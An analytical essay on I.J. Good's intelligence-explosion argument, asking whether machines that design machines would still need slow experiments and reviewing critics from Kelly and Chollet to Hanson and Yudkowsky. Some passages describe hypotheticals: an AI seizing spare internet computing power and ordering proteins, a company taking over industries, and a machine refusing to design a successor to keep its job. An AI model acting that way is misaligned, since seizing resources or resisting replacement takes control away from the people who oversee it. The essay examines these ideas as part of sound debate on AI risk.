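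Software designers of the time had the same trouble. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon describes the early time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once. Designers had only fragments of theory for predicting how a system would behave with real users. Most of the systems had serious faults at first, and most predictions of their performance were badly wrong. Although the designers were intelligent and could specify a system completely, they still had to build it to find out what it did.

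Good also considered how far money could replace careful design. He supposed that a well-designed machine of about 10⁹ components might be educated to ultraintelligence, and that a much more carelessly designed one might do as well with 10¹³, ten thousand times as many. If each component cost as much as his artificial neurons, the first machine would cost $10 billion and the second $100 trillion. The idea that size could make up for careless design owed something to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who thought a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough connections and enough possible states. In the IBM lecture, Good suggested that random connections might solve some problems of design "by simply evading them", since a large enough random net would contain any network its builder needed.

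If Good was right about this exchange, a more intelligent designer can get the same performance from fewer parts, or better performance from the same number. This is an advantage when parts are expensive. But a rich, mediocre designer can sometimes match a brilliant one by using more parts, so intelligence is less decisive than the design premise suggests.

### Whether an ultraintelligent machine would still need experiments

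All these remarks about guessing and testing concern people designing the first machine. Good never says how the first machine would design the second, so readers have to infer whether it would need experiments.

Some of what Good wrote suggests that an ultraintelligent machine would need far fewer experiments than people do. He treated theory as a substitute for experiment, and such a machine would by definition be much better at theory than people are. If it still has to test its designs, better theory could help it much more than faster thinking. Suppose people need ten rounds of trial chips, at three months a round, to get a design right. A designer that thinks a thousand times faster but still needs ten rounds will wait thirty months for the trials, while one whose theory is good enough to need only two rounds will wait six.

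Good also suggested that people might be unable to design a "canonical language", in which every statement would have a single standard form, so that a machine could tell when two sentences meant the same thing. He thought the task would be extremely hard, and perhaps logically impossible, "or perhaps it would require an ultraintelligent machine to do it!" Designing a language involves no manufacturing, so this example is close to design as pure specification. In the IBM lecture, Good imagined an automaton that rewarded itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences, and so could sometimes improve without responding to anything outside itself.

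But in the same lecture Good said that understanding depends on "both thought and experiment". He was discussing automata as well as people, and he made no exception for very intelligent ones. He defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II, and experience can improve that one too, and so on. This is close to a machine that gets better at improving itself, and it draws on experience at every level. Good counted conscious thought as "internal experience", so his definition doesn't always require a laboratory experiment.

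Even a problem that consists only of information can be too large to solve by thought alone. The fifth section of the 1965 paper discusses a library whose users request documents by listing index terms. A complete table of probabilities would need an entry for every combination of terms with every document, or 2ʷ × *d* entries for *w* terms and *d* documents. Thirty terms and a thousand documents give about a trillion. Good thought the calculation would probably be prohibitive even if it were ultraparallel. He proposed grouping related terms into clumps instead, and he preferred the name "botryology" for the study of clumps because he considered it as much an experimental science as a theory. A more intelligent designer might find a better short cut, but would probably still have to test it on real documents to see how well it worked.

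Good also thought of improvement as something that happens to hardware, which someone has to make. He wrote that a machine that refused to design its replacement could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment".

Good's earlier statement of the explosion, in the IBM lecture, does not rely on the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Once a machine is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can use it to design a better one. Machines then take over "all the problems of science and technology", and people no longer need to work. Good expected a very short transition from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". In this version machines can also build those many machines, since they do whatever work remains. In the 1965 paper, Good claims only that people need not invent anything more, so they might still do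 the building and run the tests.

Good probably expected ultraintelligence to reduce the need for experiments without ending it, and never asked how long the remaining experiments would take. He had some reason not to worry about their cost, because he estimated that the machine would be worth vastly more than anyone would spend to build it. If his estimates were anywhere near right, the owner of the first machine could easily afford to develop a second. He had no similar argument about time, and later critics of the design premise have focused on the steps that more thought cannot shorten.

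### Ashby and Minsky on machines that design machines

Ashby had approached the question from another direction. In a 1952 paper he asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, and his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book on the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gives a general account of how a machine can exceed its maker. Ashby treated design as selection, in which the designer picks one machine from all those the available parts could form. Someone who specifies exactly how a machine should behave is selecting, and so is a mechanic who chooses and assembles parts, because both rule out the alternatives. On this view there is no sharp line between specifying a machine and building it.

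Selection is measured in bits, where one bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Ashby's example is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting, either up or down, a hundred times a day, which takes 36,500 one-bit choices a year. A person could make all these choices by hand or build a thermostat to make them. Ashby supposed that making the thermostat might take 1,000 bits of selection, so the amplification over the year is about 36 times. A regulator, Ashby's word for anything that keeps a system on course, can therefore have a greater capacity than the regulator that made it.

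Ashby holds that amplification without supplementation, meaning input from another source, is as impossible as getting energy from nothing. He gives the example of a crane, whose driver moves a lever while coal or some other source supplies all the lifting power. A thermostat likewise gets its information about the temperature from the water, not from its maker.

In Ashby's terms, a machine can design something better than itself, but it has to draw on a source beyond the selection it supplies directly. A chess program that plays against itself, for example, uses the results of the games, which it can calculate from the rules without a laboratory. For a new chip or a new kind of neural net, the calculation may be impossibly large or nobody may know all the rules, in which case the designer has to build the thing and test it. Good's argument is compatible with Ashby's account as long as every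 machine in the series has such sources available.

Ashby also worked out how much the time for a selection can vary. In his example, a machine has 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, and only one combination is right. There are 25⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁷⁰, and testing them all at a million a second would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. But if each input affects only its own part of the machine, the designer can set one part at a time, which takes at most 50 × 25, or 1,250, trials. Ashby calls such a machine reducible. The number of experiments a designer needs therefore depends on what it is designing as well as on its intelligence. A densely connected net like Good's is likely to be one of the harder cases, because a change in one place can affect the behaviour of the whole.

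In the IBM lecture, Good compared design with selection. He called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" but said that people could control artificial selection intelligently. This was one of his reasons for thinking that an artificial brain might take decades to develop, rather than the many millions of years that natural brains took. Intelligence helps in selection mainly by ruling out bad options before anyone tries them.

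Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints part of an article in which the American AI researcher Marvin Minsky described what a program would need to improve itself. It would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. Given a model of its own workings, it could then treat self-improvement as another problem to solve. Minsky saw no reason why a machine could not do this. The programs of 1966 were not quite good enough, because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he expected that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

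Minsky's prediction is close to Good's, but he states a condition that the design premise leaves out, which is that a machine must be able to tell whether a change it finds is an improvement. Good had worried about this in the IBM lecture, where he asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved its way of classifying things. If the things are points in space that fall into clusters, statisticians have a formula for how well a classification separates them. For less tidy material, Good thought the machine would need some measure, even a poor one, of how simple a hypothesis is. People lack such a measure and rely on the aesthetic pleasure they take in simplicity.

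It is harder to compare a successor with its maker when the ability in question is design. A few hundred games between the two are enough to show whether the successor plays better chess. To find out whether it is a better designer, someone has to let it design a machine and then test that machine. If the new machine is itself a designer, the test has to include what it designs.

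## The case that designing machines takes more than intelligence

A designer who has to build and test each machine needs factories, instruments and time as well as ideas. Several critics conclude that intelligence matters much less to design than Good assumed. Most of them accept that people may one day build a machine cleverer than any person, but they doubt that it would be a far better designer or that its successors would arrive quickly.

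### Problems that need experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine Wired, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that anyone intelligent enough can solve a problem just by thinking about it. His essay *Thinkism*, posted on his blog The Technium in late 2008, attacks a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out in a few more how to design artificial proteins, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced ones. Kelly writes that "not much" would really happen the day after such an AI appeared.

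Kelly's reason is that thought cannot supply missing data. Biologists don't fully know how cells age, and a superhuman intelligence that read everything they have published still wouldn't know, because the answer isn't there. Someone has to do the experiments, and these are slow because the cell's metabolism is slow. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He argues that simulations don't solve this problem, because someone has to check them against the real process, which runs at its own speed.

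None of his examples is a machine that designs machines, but the objection easily applies to one, since Good himself expected people to design the first one largely by trial and error.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, separates how much data a designer needs from how fast the designer can get it. Greater intelligence might reduce the amount needed. For example, the Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, but the first one on record flew in 1783. In one study, half the respondents recognised Napoleon from a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels. But people who recognise Napoleon have seen him many times before, so they only need the 42 pixels to pick out his face from those they already know. And although the balloon shows that people can overlook an invention for centuries, we can't infer from it how many better computer designs they are overlooking now.

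The reply is more convincing about the speed of experiments. A better designer could run each one faster, learn more from it, run many at once, or choose more useful ones. Biology and chemistry laboratories already use robots to run many tests in parallel. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. The numbers are only an illustration, but the idea is sound, because good experimenters do learn more from their experiments than bad ones. Parallel trials help less when each trial depends on the result of the last.

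The protein problem in Kelly's scenario has since provided some evidence for both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, and far more quickly. Its predictions replaced a great many further experiments, but it had learned from more than 100,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over several decades.

Kelly hopes that AI will speed up scientific discovery significantly, and he expects it to ask questions that no person would ask. His view is compatible with very fast change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This could happen even if the first day were as uneventful as Kelly expects.

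His objection does rule out the most extreme version of the explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines the "generation time", the time from one improvement to the next. Growth can become infinite by a definite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, which can't happen while each generation has to wait for an experiment of fixed length. But the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, so an explosion could still be very fast.

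### Intel and the economy around it

Naam points out that Intel uses its chips to design better chips, which suggests that machines have been helping to design machines for decades without an explosion. Vinding adds that a new machine depends on an enormous collection of existing tools, and that human ingenuity is only one part of the system that produces it. Programs already make calculations for designers that no person could make, so in that sense superhuman intellectual ability has long been part of machine design.

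Vinding then supposes that a million times as many agents suddenly became available to write software. Even if a shortage of programmers had been the main obstacle until then, which Vinding doubts, developers would soon run short of something else, such as hardware or energy. Getting more of those would require expanding much of the rest of the economy. Whether intelligence can explode therefore depends on whether the economy can. Vinding accepts that world economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but sees recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware as a reason for scepticism.

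Vinding also doubts that intelligence is a single thing that could explode, because the ability to achieve goals comes from many tools, including the brain. Similarly, a country's GDP is one informative number that depends on countless things, and people don't expect it to explode once it reaches a certain level. Chalmers's version of the argument partly avoids this objection because it requires only that one capacity, such as programming, feeds back on itself, but it still faces the problem of hardware and energy shortages.

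Yudkowsky had already considered Intel in a late 2008 blog debate with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He argued that people remained the slow part of the loop. He compared Intel to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. The bond raises the person's income slightly, but the gain doesn't compound. Yudkowsky suggested testing the strength of a loop by changing one part and seeing how much the rest responds. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the number of transistors on a chip would double every nineteen months instead of every eighteen. With computers from ten years in the future, it might double every seventeen.

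The response would be very different if the engineers were programs running on Intel's chips, as in a speed explosion. Chips six doublings faster would make them work 64 times as fast. But Yudkowsky assumes here that the engineers' robots and sensors speed up too, so they never have to wait for the factory.

Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct his guess, and a former employee, whom Hanson later identified as the chip expert Jed Harris, did so in the comments on *sustained strong recursion*, the post that contained it. Harris thought Intel's progress was probably close to proportional to its computing power, because its designers depended so heavily on simulation. With computers from ten years in the future, he thought, they might finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. In practice, the cycles had stayed about the same length because the chips had become hundreds of times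 more complex, and designing them used up the extra computing power. Yudkowsky admitted he had had no idea how much Intel relied on simulating the physics of its chips.

This makes Naam's example stronger than Yudkowsky first allowed. Intel had a powerful feedback loop between its chips and its design work, but no explosion followed. Harris gave two reasons for this. First, progress often depended on how quickly people could try out and adapt their software tools, which supports Yudkowsky's reply. Second, better manufacturing processes required a lot of physical experiments, many of which faster computers wouldn't speed up. Harris was cautious about the second reason, having never designed such processes. If Harris was right on both, replacing the engineers with faster machines would remove the first limit but not the second.

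Another commenter, Tim Tyler, thought that looking at a single company's response to faster computers, as Yudkowsky did, understates the feedback loop, because much of it runs through other companies. Intel's chips help people elsewhere write software and design components, which Intel then uses. Vinding would agree that the loop runs through other companies, but not that it is leading to an intelligence explosion.

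### What people can do with their tools

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg also argue that people vary more in "techne", which includes the use of technology, than in individual intelligence. They conclude that machines would probably take a long time to overtake human techne. If people's intelligence falls within a narrow range, a steadily improving machine would pass the least and the most intelligent person at nearly the same time. But an engineer with a chip factory can do vastly more than an equally clever farmer with a plough, so a machine might outdo the farmer decades before it outdid the engineer. Jebari and Lundborg infer that human organisations could control AI, and they recommend working out how.

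The best reply is that a machine might acquire techne much faster than people do. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human has to learn from scratch, whereas one program can copy knowledge from another. A machine could also use software tools directly, without a screen and keyboard. This reply works well for the part of techne that is information. But a machine can't copy a chip factory, so it has to persuade the owner to let it use one or wait for someone to build another.

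Even a prolonged transition could end in an intelligence explosion. The variation in ability among people affects how long machines take to surpass everyone, but it doesn't limit how fast they improve after that. Machines that had outdone the best-equipped laboratory would have the practical skill to design better machines, and Good's argument could start from there.

### Chollet's case that civilisation does the designing

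François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the neural-net software Keras, rejects the explosion altogether. He published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017, and Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group in Berkeley.)

Chollet argues that a brain can't be intelligent apart from its body, its upbringing and its surroundings. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to a body with hands and a mouth. Children who grow up without human company never acquire language. A gifted person ten thousand years ago would have known perhaps 5,000 words and no writing, and would have had few chances to use those gifts. Improving only the brain to increase intelligence is like speeding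 up only the conveyor belt to increase a factory's output.

Chollet argues that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and institutions. In his view, no individual could build a superhuman AI. Civilisation may eventually build one through a huge collective effort, but that AI will be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself. Civilisation has also long been improving its own ability to solve problems, and Chollet thinks progress has been roughly linear. He says physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although far more resources were available. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields, and when one part of a system improves quickly, bottlenecks in other parts hold it back.

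Chollet supports his claim that no intelligence is general with the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule estimates the chance of heads as 151/227, or about two thirds. Someone who already knew that a certain coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time would predict that coin slightly better, but would be no good at predicting other coins. The rule gives a good estimate of any coin's bias within a few hundred flips. It can't beat chance on a fair coin, and it misses patterns such as strict alternation, which a person would notice. People are therefore more general predictors than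 the rule, and the rule is more general than a fixed guess of 73 per cent, although none of the three does well on every sequence.

This answers the theorem well, because Good's machine only has to solve problems that arise in the actual world, including the design of machines. Chollet's 2017 observation that AI systems were extremely specialised is also out of date, since a single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions about medicine.

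Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, to show that one machine can outdo a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries. The program started with only the rules and became far better than any human player after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky also describes a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum. He takes Kasparov's win as a sign that people combine their abilities inefficiently, as Solomonoff had suspected.

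But games are an unusually easy case, because a program can play an enormous number of them in three days and get each result immediately. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human knowledge when it can run its own trials with little time or money. Chollet's argument would still be plausible where trials take a lot of either, as they often do for chips and neural nets. AlphaGo Zero also did not design its own successor.

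Chollet also states that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky finds this hard to believe. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times as fast, because the experiments would hold them back. Yudkowsky expects an explosion, and his figure is a guess, but if Chollet is right, progress would hardly speed up at all, and Chollet doesn't explain why.

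Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree about progress partly because they measure different things. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially, while Chollet is talking about scientific discoveries. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that scientific progress has not accelerated recently, but he blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hinder a single machine.

In a blog post about Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts more of its account than Yudkowsky does. He agrees that individuals who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use their discoveries to make further discoveries. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and computer simulations help physicists. Barak also thinks that even a simulated population of average people would speed up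 science if it were large and fast enough. But he expects progress to come instead from people continuing to use their tools and knowledge to make better ones, at an accelerating pace.

His position exposes a gap in Chollet's argument. Even if civilisation rather than any single brain designs machines, civilisation might get better at it faster and faster, and machines might come to make up most of that civilisation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how many AI agents with general abilities like a person's could divide up work as a research institution does and solve problems beyond any one of them. The paper leaves open whether copies of a single language model would gain much from working together.

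Evans and colleagues studied two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning resembled a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. By prompting and strengthening these exchanges, the researchers found that this debate helps explain why the models do better on hard problems. It increases on its own when developers reward models only for correct answers. So one machine can reproduce some of the benefit of a group, at least in reasoning, but an internal debate can't provide the results of an experiment that nobody has done.

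Evans and colleagues reject the picture of a single mind improving itself. They argue that past jumps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. They expect the next jump to come from billions of people interacting with even larger numbers of AI agents. They disagree with Good about what will explode, but they do expect an explosion and say it has already begun.

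### A few deep insights or many small ones

Much of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is about what a designer has to find to make a better mind. Hanson introduces the problem with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to privately use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asks what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

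The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team famously demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart foresaw the technology unusually well, but the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools sped up his own engineering too little for the gains to compound.

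Hanson thinks minds are like tools in this respect. He distinguishes a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content, the many small pieces that developers can add separately. If architecture matters most, one project with a few brilliant ideas might leave all the others behind, but if content does, AI will improve as many developers add to it and borrow from one another.

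Hanson supports the second view with the experience of Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s wrote a self-improving program called Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated of its kind. Lenat concluded that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little, so he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form that a program could use. Hanson also compares minds to cities. Land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because the city worked so well, but nobody had a deep theory of why it did. Cities work well when people get many details right, and Hanson expects the same of minds.

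Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in it with a meaningless symbol to see what the program could still do. Hanson objected that the same treatment would leave a person unable to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky sees intelligence as the ability to learn rather than a store of things already learned, and he thinks that ability depends mostly on architecture. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our DNA and have brains with a similar overall layout, yet nobody can explain to one that Paris is the capital of France. So a limited change in brain design can make an enormous difference. Human brains also have obvious faults, and their cells work at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, which suggests to Yudkowsky that designers could greatly improve on them.

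Hanson accepted that evolution had probably left large improvements to be found, but they could still be hard to find. Someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy, he remarked, without having any idea how to make a car. He also estimated that a machine would need to double its power more than sixty times to go from insignificance to being able to take over the world. Twenty insights that each doubled its power would multiply it about a million times (2²⁰), which he considered nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky thought sixty doublings were far too many for the sudden part of the process. He expected developers to spend some years bringing the machine to a critical point, after which it would improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could build things molecule by molecule.

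The language models of 2026 partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on that point, because developers have since got very broad abilities by training a general architecture on ordinary text, without anyone entering facts by hand as Lenat's staff did. But Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need less data and less computing than a human being, and he dismissed people who hoped to get intelligence from neural nets on a big enough computer without understanding how intelligence works. Language models use enormous amounts of text and computing power. The text also gives them large parts of what people already know, which Hanson had said an AI would have to inherit.

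Content therefore mattered as much as Hanson thought, but a program could learn it in months once people had found a suitable architecture. This weakens the design premise somewhat, because a brilliant designer without the text or the computers could not have built these models. Later models can start from what people have already collected, so the next large improvement may not need as much new content.

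Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest. Hanson granted that AI as a whole might grow very quickly. Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep up with one another than that people will keep up with AIs. Good's conclusion concerns only whether people will keep up with machines.

### How much of this counts against Good

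Chollet is the only one of these critics who says outright that an explosion can't happen. To prove this, he has to show that an AI could never do the work of the civilisation that made it, however many copies of it were running. Naam claims only that machines can improve themselves without growth running away. Intel's history supports this claim, which is enough to refute Good's view that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Vinding goes further than Naam in doubting that economic growth will explode, but doesn't claim that it can't.

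Kelly gives reasons to expect a slower explosion, as do Jebari and Lundborg. In Hanson's view, many companies and many AIs would take part. If they improved together, human intelligence could still end up far behind, even though no single machine designed the rest. Harris's account of Intel supports Kelly's objection, because it identifies a step that faster thinking would not have removed.

Some critics attack claims that Good never made. He gave no timetable, so the scenario in which a courier brings the proteins after two days isn't his. In a later piece on The Technium, Kelly lists five assumptions behind the belief in superhuman AI, including that intelligence can expand without limit. Good needs to assume only that any limit is far above the human level. Chollet objects to treating intelligence as a "brain in jar", but Good wanted his machine to have a teacher, ordinary language and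 perhaps a robot's body. The point that people with very high IQs seldom gain power over others doesn't affect Good's argument, since the passage is about designing machines. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* takes Good to mean that intelligence is zero-sum, so that machines gain it at our expense. He wrote only that machines would get far ahead of us, which could happen without our losing anything.

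The 1965 argument is only about designing machines, but in the IBM lecture Good expected machines to take over the rest of science as well. Kelly's examples from biology and physics apply to that broader prediction, and Good had no answer to Kelly's point that experiments on ageing cells and subatomic particles take time.

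## Whether Good expected new kinds of machine or better versions of the first

The number of experiments a designer needs depends partly on how much the new machine differs from the old one. A designer who adds parts to a working machine has some reason to expect the larger version to behave like the smaller one, while a designer who tries a completely new kind of machine has little evidence of how it will behave until it is running. Kelly's point about slow experiments is therefore a stronger objection to a series of radical inventions than to a series of ever larger copies. Good wrote very little about which of these would follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and his paper contains some support for each.

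### Expansion, refinement and new principles

Suppose people have built the neural net that Good sketched. The simplest way to improve it is expansion, which means adding hardware and keeping the architecture. A net of five billion units grows to ten billion, with the same kinds of unit, pattern of connections and way of learning.

Refinement keeps the basic plan but changes the details. Good gives attention span as an example. He considered a span of about twenty assemblies, or ten seconds of thought, essential to intelligence, and suggested that a machine with a somewhat longer span might outperform a brain.

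A machine that works on new principles has a different basic plan. It might have no neural net and instead reason in the canonical language that Good thought people might be unable to design. A new material alone would not be enough. Good imagined that people might make the early, small machines from DNA, but a DNA net could have the same architecture as an electronic one.

These categories overlap. Good thought there must be a limit to the useful attention span "for a given cost in equipment". A longer span allows more complex thoughts, and beyond some point the net would be too small to handle the relationships between them. To go further, a designer would have to expand the net as well as refine it. It can also be hard to say where refinement ends and a new principle begins. Rosenblatt's perceptron and the language models of 2026 are all neural nets, but the perceptron had nothing like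 the language models' attention mechanism. That mechanism is a refinement if the architecture is defined broadly as "a net that learns by changing its connections", but a new principle if the definition is narrower.

### The case for new principles

The clearest hint that Good expected new kinds of machine is in his opening paragraph, which Virginia Tech's library catalogue reprints as the paper's abstract. He writes that the first ultraintelligent machine will most likely contain a vast neural net, but that ultraintelligent machines will design all its successors, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good assumes here that the machines will come up with new principles, which would be an odd way to predict a series of larger nets. He also believed that they would be far better than he was at designing machines, which is a good reason to expect designs he could not foresee.

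Good's discussion of meaning suggests an example of something that machines might invent and people might not. Designers who relied on a canonical language would have to solve every problem about meaning before they could build the machine. They could avoid this by using a neural net, which might learn meanings from experience. The net was therefore partly a substitute for understanding how meaning works. An ultraintelligent machine that had this understanding could design a successor that didn't need the substitute. Good never draws this conclusion, though it fits what he wrote.

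In his 1959 IBM lecture, Good similarly remarks that it may be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. People who built the first machine this way would not know which of its features made it intelligent. A cleverer designer might find out, keep those features and discard the rest.

Good's argument depends on an ultraintelligent machine being better than people at design, which also counts against a series of machines that differ only in size. Ordering more of the same parts takes money and a factory but not much ingenuity, so if later machines needed nothing else, skill at design would hardly matter. Expansion alone would also soon become too expensive. Starting from Good's $100 billion for a simulated human being, ten doublings would bring the price to more than $100 trillion. Going further would require cheaper or better parts, which somebody would have to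 design.

His prediction that the explosion will transform society in an "unimaginable way" is weaker evidence, because "unimaginable" describes the change in society rather than the machines. Millions of identical machines, each much cleverer than any person, could have changed the world beyond anything people imagined in 1965.

### The case for larger and better versions

The other reading starts from Good's reply to Bowden. Good wrote that if people could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, then "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence". He mentions no discovery needed to get from the first machine to the second. The extra money would presumably go toward more units or faster ones.

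Good's remarks about apes support the same reading. If most of the struggle lies in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, then getting from there through human intelligence to ultraintelligence is the easier part. He told his audience at IBM that a chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as a person's. If a modest difference between two similar brains separates chimpanzees from people, another modest difference might separate people from an ultraintelligent machine. In the 1965 paper he joked, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!", after citing a source that credited whales with about three times as many neurons as people.

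Chimpanzees and whales are better evidence for refining a machine than for enlarging it. If chimpanzees have nearly as many neurons as people, the number of neurons can't explain why only people do science. And if whales have three times as many as people, tripling a machine's hardware wouldn't guarantee ultraintelligence.

Good's theory of memory also gives little reason to expect much from doubling the hardware. He guessed that each assembly occupies about a thirtieth of the cortex, so two unrelated assemblies would share about 1/900 of it and three would share 1/27,000. These shared neurons allow a combination of ideas to act as a clue in its own right, and Good attributed much of the brain's skill at recall to such combinations. In a cortex of five billion neurons, six assemblies share about seven neurons, but seven assemblies share less than one, so the limit is about six. Doubling the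 number of neurons would not raise the limit, because seven assemblies would still share only about half a neuron. Reaching seven would take more than four times as many neurons as the cortex has, and reaching eight would take thirty times that number. Good did not think the limit was a serious handicap, because combinations of so many things seldom matter. But by his own figures the extra money would not buy larger combinations, and he never said what it would buy instead.

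Good did describe other ways the first machine might outdo people. It could record all its experiences on film, with the time of each, and so have perfect recall. Its ordinary computer might calculate probabilities faster, so it could consider combinations of clues that a brain ignores. With these additions and a longer attention span, the machine would be an improved version of a human mind rather than a new kind.

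In the IBM lecture, Good guessed that efficient thinking machines would "ultimately" combine a general-purpose computer with networks whose connections were partly random. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the networks would do the rest. He compared this to the division between the conscious and unconscious mind. The 1965 paper leaves out this guess, but its first ultraintelligent machine has the same two main parts. If "ultimately" includes machines that other machines design, Good expected in 1959 that even the last of them would share the basic plan of the first. However, he made the guess just before raising the possibility of a machine designing a better one, so he may only have meant the machines that people would eventually build.

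### The machine that refuses

Good's reply to a science-fiction story, which he does not name, is the hardest passage to classify. In the story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good did not think this problem would be insuperable, even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". The gradual change and added equipment suggest an expansion of the existing machine, but "out of all recognition" suggests a new kind.

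The phrase "out of all recognition" may be only an idiom for a very large change. A village that grows into a city changes out of all recognition, though it still consists of streets and houses. Similarly, a net that kept acquiring units might become unrecognisably large and capable while still working the same way.

But new equipment need not mean more neurons. Good's first machine already includes an ordinary computer and a system for looking up stored information, which work differently from its neural net. A machine could add a new kind of device, give it more and more of the work, and finally remove the net. No single step would be large, yet the machine would end up working on new principles. The passage is compatible with either outcome, so it doesn't show which one Good expected.

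Gradual change has a disadvantage that Good does not mention. A machine that rebuilds itself has to keep working after every change, or it can't make the next one, whereas a machine that builds a separate successor can design it from scratch and needs only the finished version to work. Some excellent designs may be out of reach of a machine that rebuilds itself, because every gradual route to them passes through a version that works badly. The machine could avoid this by building and testing a complete replacement before merging with it, but then it would have designed the rival that gradual change was meant to avoid.

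Good's reply addresses the motive in the story, since a machine that improves itself keeps its job. It would not satisfy a machine that wanted to stay as it was, which could find changing beyond recognition as unwelcome as being replaced. Chalmers treats such reluctance as a serious possibility. People might design machines that don't want successors, or the machines might be intelligent enough to see that successors would be against their interests. A defender of the explosion can answer that it takes only one machine that strongly wants to create better ones. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that machine is the first to surpass people. If other machines have already done so, they might be able to control it.

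Good's list of ethical problems included whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it becomes obsolete. This question arises only if some later machines are separate from the earlier ones, so he seems to have thought that machines might replace one another as well as rebuild themselves.

An AI system can produce an intelligence explosion by improving its own files or by building an entirely new system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts both as recursive self-improvement.

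### Whether Good made a prediction at all

Perhaps Good didn't know whether later machines would use new principles or improve on the first machine's design. That is the plainest reading of "who am I to guess". His title mentions only the *first* ultraintelligent machine, and very few of his remarks concern any other.

Most of the evidence that Good expected larger and better versions concerns the first ultraintelligent machine. His remark about doubling the cost compares a machine of ordinary ability with an ultraintelligent one. People would presumably build both, so the remark describes the last step before the explosion. Human designers would also be the ones struggling to reach the intelligence of an ape, and the film and the longer attention span are ideas for the machine they would build. Good could consistently have believed that people would reach ultraintelligence by enlarging something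 like a brain, and that machines would then abandon the brain as a model.

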